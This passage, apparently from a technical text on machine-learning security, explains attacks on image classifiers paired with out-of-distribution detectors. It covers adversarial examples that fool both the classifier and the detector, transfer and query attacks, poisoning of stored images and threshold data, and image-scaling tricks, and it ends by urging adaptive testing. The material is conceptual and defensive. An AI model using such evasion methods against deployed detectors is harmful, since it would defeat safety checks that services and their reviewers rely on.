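$$f(g(x+\delta)) \neq y \qquad \text{and} \qquad S(x+\delta) \ge \lambda$$

If the detector uses the classifier's confidence as its score, an ordinary adversarial example may already fool both, since such examples often produce confident errors. For other scores, an attacker who knows the detector can search for an image that fools both it and the classifier. Attackers without that knowledge can try a transfer attack, or send queries and learn from which images the system refuses.

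An attacker may also alter familiar images so that they look unfamiliar and are refused. This could make a service unusable or overwhelm the people who review refused images. Lowering the threshold would reduce the damage, but would also let more unfamiliar images through.

Poisoning can affect the detector as well as the classifier. A KNN detector treats its stored training images as familiar, so poisoned images among them can make similar images look familiar later. Poisoned images in the set used to choose the threshold can raise or lower it.

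In an image-scaling attack, the attacker may not need to fool the detector. If the resized picture shows an ordinary shark, a detector that examines only the network's input has no basis for rejecting it.

Tests on naturally unfamiliar images do not measure resistance to these attacks. As with other defences, developers need to test the classifier and detector together against an attacker who knows how both work. Shin and Kim leave such tests of CANARY to future work.
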